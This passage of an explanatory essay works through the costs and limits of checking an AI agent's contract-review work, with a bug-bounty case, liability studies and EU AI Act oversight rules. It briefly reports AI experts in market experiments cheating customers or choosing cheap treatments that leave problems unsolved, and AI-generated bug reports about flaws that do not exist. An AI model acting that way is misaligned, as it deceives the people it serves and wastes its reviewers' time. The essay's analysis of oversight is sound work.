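A full review is cheaper than the AI checker if the lawyer reads the 28 contracts the checker flags, which adds about £1,110. The £15,600 leaves out this cost but assumes that somebody corrects the flagged errors and recognises the false alarms. If that work cost nothing, the AI checker would be cheaper at any price below £400.

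The last plan works because some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose an error costs £1,400 on each of the 100 largest contracts and £200 on each of the rest, which still averages £500. Reading a contract is worth the money when

p × L > r

where L is the loss from an error and r is the price of reading. With p at 13%, reading a large contract saves £182 on average and reading a small one saves £26, against a fee of £40. The firm could also run the AI checker on the 300 small contracts and have the lawyer read the 21 or so that it flags. This would bring the total down to about £9,500 plus the checker's price.

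At the average loss of £500, reading an entry is worth the cost when the chance of an error is above 8%. That makes an entry that has passed one checker (8.4%) just worth reading, but not one that has passed two independent checkers (5.3%). If the lawyer read only the entries that either checker flagged, the total for the folder would be about £11,200 plus the price of the checkers. If the checkers shared blind spots, the total would be about £16,700, and the firm would gain nothing from paying for the extra checker.

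These totals depend heavily on the inputs. The lawyer's sample gave an error rate between 6% and 23%. At 6%, doing nothing costs £12,000, less than the full review. If the lawyer catches only 80% of errors, the full review costs £21,200, including the cost of the errors missed. In both cases, reading only the most costly contracts is cheaper than the full review.

### When an error cannot be undone

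The £500 is the cost of an error that is never corrected. Suppose the firm would notice 80% of the wrong entries in time and fix each for £50. The expected cost of an error then falls to £140, and a 13% chance of one has an expected cost of about £18. The firm would do better to fix errors as it notices them than to pay £40 each time to check for one.

The firm has no such second chance with notices. If wrongly ending a contract it depends on would cost £20,000, and the lawyer charges £40 to read a notice, reading it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 0.2%. Starting from 13%, a notice would have to pass nine independent checkers as good as the AI judge to get below that. The panel of nine real judges described earlier was about as good as two independent ones. The lawyer can read all 18 notices for £720.

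Averages are also a poor guide when one mistake could close the firm. A 1% chance of losing £2 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of £20,000, but a small firm might survive only the £20,000 loss. It should limit what the agent can do so that a £2 million loss can't happen.

### Accepting, holding, redoing or refusing

The firm doesn't have to make one decision for the whole job.

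| Decision | When it makes sense | In the contract example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The conditions are met and a further check would cost more than it saves | Small contracts that passed the checks |
| Accept in part | The employee can separate the reliable entries from the rest | The 59 entries the lawyer read and corrected |
| Hold | The outcome will soon be visible and waiting costs little | Contracts whose suppliers haven't yet confirmed an end date |
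| Redo | The cause of the errors is known | Contracts that run from the date of first delivery |
| Refuse | Checking and repairing would cost more than having the work done properly | A batch with errors throughout and no clear cause |

The firm can hold off on a decision only until the last day for giving notice. If it waits longer, it has in effect chosen to renew. Redoing the work without knowing what went wrong may repeat the errors.

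Once the agent has sent a notice, it is too late for the firm to reject it. The firm can ask the supplier to disregard the notice, but the supplier may be glad to be rid of the contract. The firm therefore needs to decide on each notice before the agent sends it.

### What a track record allows

Suppose the agent also reviews the firm's new contracts each month, and the lawyer checks a random sample. After 59 correct entries in a row, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. That is under the 8% at which a full review is worthwhile, so the firm could stop full reviews of ordinary contracts and check only the sample.

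The same reasoning gives a different answer for notices where a mistake could cost £20,000. Showing that the error rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 correct notices in a row, more than a small firm is likely to send in decades. A good record can justify giving the agent more work where mistakes are inexpensive and correctable, but it can hardly ever justify letting the agent take expensive and irreversible steps without review. The record should also include only known outcomes, so a notice sent last month without complaint shouldn't count as a success yet.

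A record is useful only if the customer acts on it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents played both experts and customers for 16 rounds. In some markets, customers could recognise each expert from one round to the next. When the experts were told to maximise their own earnings, a group of four customers earned $55 if they could recognise the experts and $160 if they couldn't. The customers kept going to experts who cheated them, as long as prices were low. When the experts had no stated goal, recognition helped, and customers earned $184 instead of $103. Human customers may behave differently, but a firm can guard against the same mistake by deciding beforehand how many errors would end the agent's wider permissions.

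The calculation also assumes that future work resembles the work already checked. Even related tasks can be very different, as in software security. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, Microsoft, which started using Anthropic's Mythos model around April 2026, fixed 79 flaws in its products in March and 966 in September. But when researchers at the password company 1Password tested AI-written repairs in August, 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that success at finding flaws is weak evidence of success at fixing them. Likewise, an agent that classifies supplier contracts well may still draft bad notices or misread a lease.

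A record also loses much of its value when the model changes, even if the task stays the same. The new version may be better on average but worse on this firm's contracts. It may also make new kinds of mistakes, and the firm measured its checker's catch rate only on the old kinds. After an update, the firm should rerun its known-answer items and return to closer review until a new sample supports relaxing it. The old record is still useful as a list of contracts that caused trouble.

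### Why checking falls behind

The lawyer's fee for reading a contract doesn't fall when the agent gets cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* builds a theory of the whole economy on this difference. It ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate, from i = 0 to i = 1, and gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to check = w × t / S

Here K is computing power combined with reusable knowledge, w is the human wage, S is the checker's experience, and t is the time until it becomes clear whether the result was right. This time can be milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment. Waiting counts as a cost because the checker is responsible for the result in the meantime.

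An organisation gives a task to an agent when automating it costs less than the wage, and checks the result when checking costs less than its budget for that. With the wage set to 1, raising K from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the share of tasks worth automating from 20% to 80%. The cost of checking doesn't depend on K, so it stays the same. As K rises, more tasks therefore fall into what the paper calls the runaway risk zone, where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

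In the theory, the gap can grow in two ways. People gain experience by doing routine work, so S falls as agents take that work over. Organisations may also use AI to check AI, which looks cheap but misses errors that the AIs share, as when the firm added a checker and the chance of an error stayed at 8.4%. Better monitoring tools and training can narrow the gap.

The paper proposes capping the amount of agent work so that the faulty, unchecked part stays within a fixed risk budget. The firm can calculate the cap by dividing the number of undetected errors it can tolerate by the error rate. If it can tolerate four, it can accept about 47 unread entries at an error rate of 8.4%, or about 75 at 5.3%.

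All of this follows from assumptions about how the costs behave, not from measurements of them. A recent event offers a rough test.

### Google's bug-bounty pause

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products through its open-source bounty programme. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* quotes the company's explanation that "the vast majority" of these submissions "are not valid". Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain, the programme's other main subject, and has promised an update in early 2027.

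Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google warned in March of a surge in AI-generated reports, including some about flaws that didn't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already closed their own bug bounty in January for similar reasons.

This fits the theory's central claim. AI made reports cheap to write, but somebody at Google still had to check them, and the surge overwhelmed the reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. The cost of finding one real flaw this way is

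cost per real flaw = cost of checking a report / share of reports that are valid

If each reported flaw takes an hour to check and half of them are real, finding a real one takes two hours on average. If only one in twenty is real, it takes twenty hours. Checking can therefore come to need more time than is available, even if each report is no harder to check than before.

Other parts of the story fit the theory less well. The main concern in the theory is that organisations will use unchecked work because it is cheap, but Google refused it, at the risk of missing some real flaws. People sending reports to Google had almost nothing to lose by sending a bad one. Microsoft's rise from 79 to 966 fixes suggests that useful output can grow quickly when the company using the AI also pays for the checking, although the count doesn't show what that checking cost or how good the fixes were.

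The contract firm can apply the same lesson to its agent. Every doubtful entry takes up the lawyer's time, so a program should send back any entry without a matching quotation before the lawyer sees it.

### Who bears the loss

The calculations so far assume that the firm pays for every error. Suppose that 70% of the £500 loss falls on the supplier instead. Reading a contract then saves the firm about £20 on average, so it won't pay the £40 fee, even though the check would save the two businesses £65 between them. The company that sells the agent may have a similar reason to check too little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that liability and compulsory insurance would correct this by making whoever deploys the agent pay for its errors. It also predicts that sellers will start competing on their promises to cover losses.

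Erlei tested how liability affects markets in which people buy from an AI expert. The study recruited people online as customers and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expert, instructed to maximise the seller's earnings. The "verifiable treatment" rule let customers see which treatment they received, while liability required the expert to solve the problem. The table shows each market's income as a share of the maximum possible.

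| Rule | Human expert | AI expert |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 61% | 37% |
| Verifiable treatment | 65% | 39% |
| Liability | 84% | 84% |

Without any rule, 44% of customers approached the AI expert and 66% approached human experts. Customers' caution about the AI made sense, because it always chose the cheap treatment, which left large problems unsolved. Under a liability rule, about 78% approached each kind of expert.

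Even under liability, four customers together earned 7.6 points with the AI expert, compared with 10.1 with human experts, because the AI expert charged high prices. The game's liability rule was also much stronger than real liability, since an expert could not leave a problem unsolved. A real customer has to notice the failure, prove it and collect the money. The contract firm should check whether the seller's terms cover an invalid notice, how long it has to claim, and how much the seller would pay.

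### The legal duty to use competent overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they run (Agent Liability EU, *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements*). Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use such systems in their work, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

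Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment did not change the competence requirement itself. Organisations already have a more general duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

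Contract review isn't among the high-risk uses that the National Law Review names, so Article 26 probably wouldn't apply to this job even if the firm were in the EU. It could apply if the firm used an agent to rank job applicants. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A manager who can't tell a sound ranking from an unfair one would be hard to describe as competent, however complete the agent's run record. The firm would have to train that manager or give the job to someone who can tell the difference.
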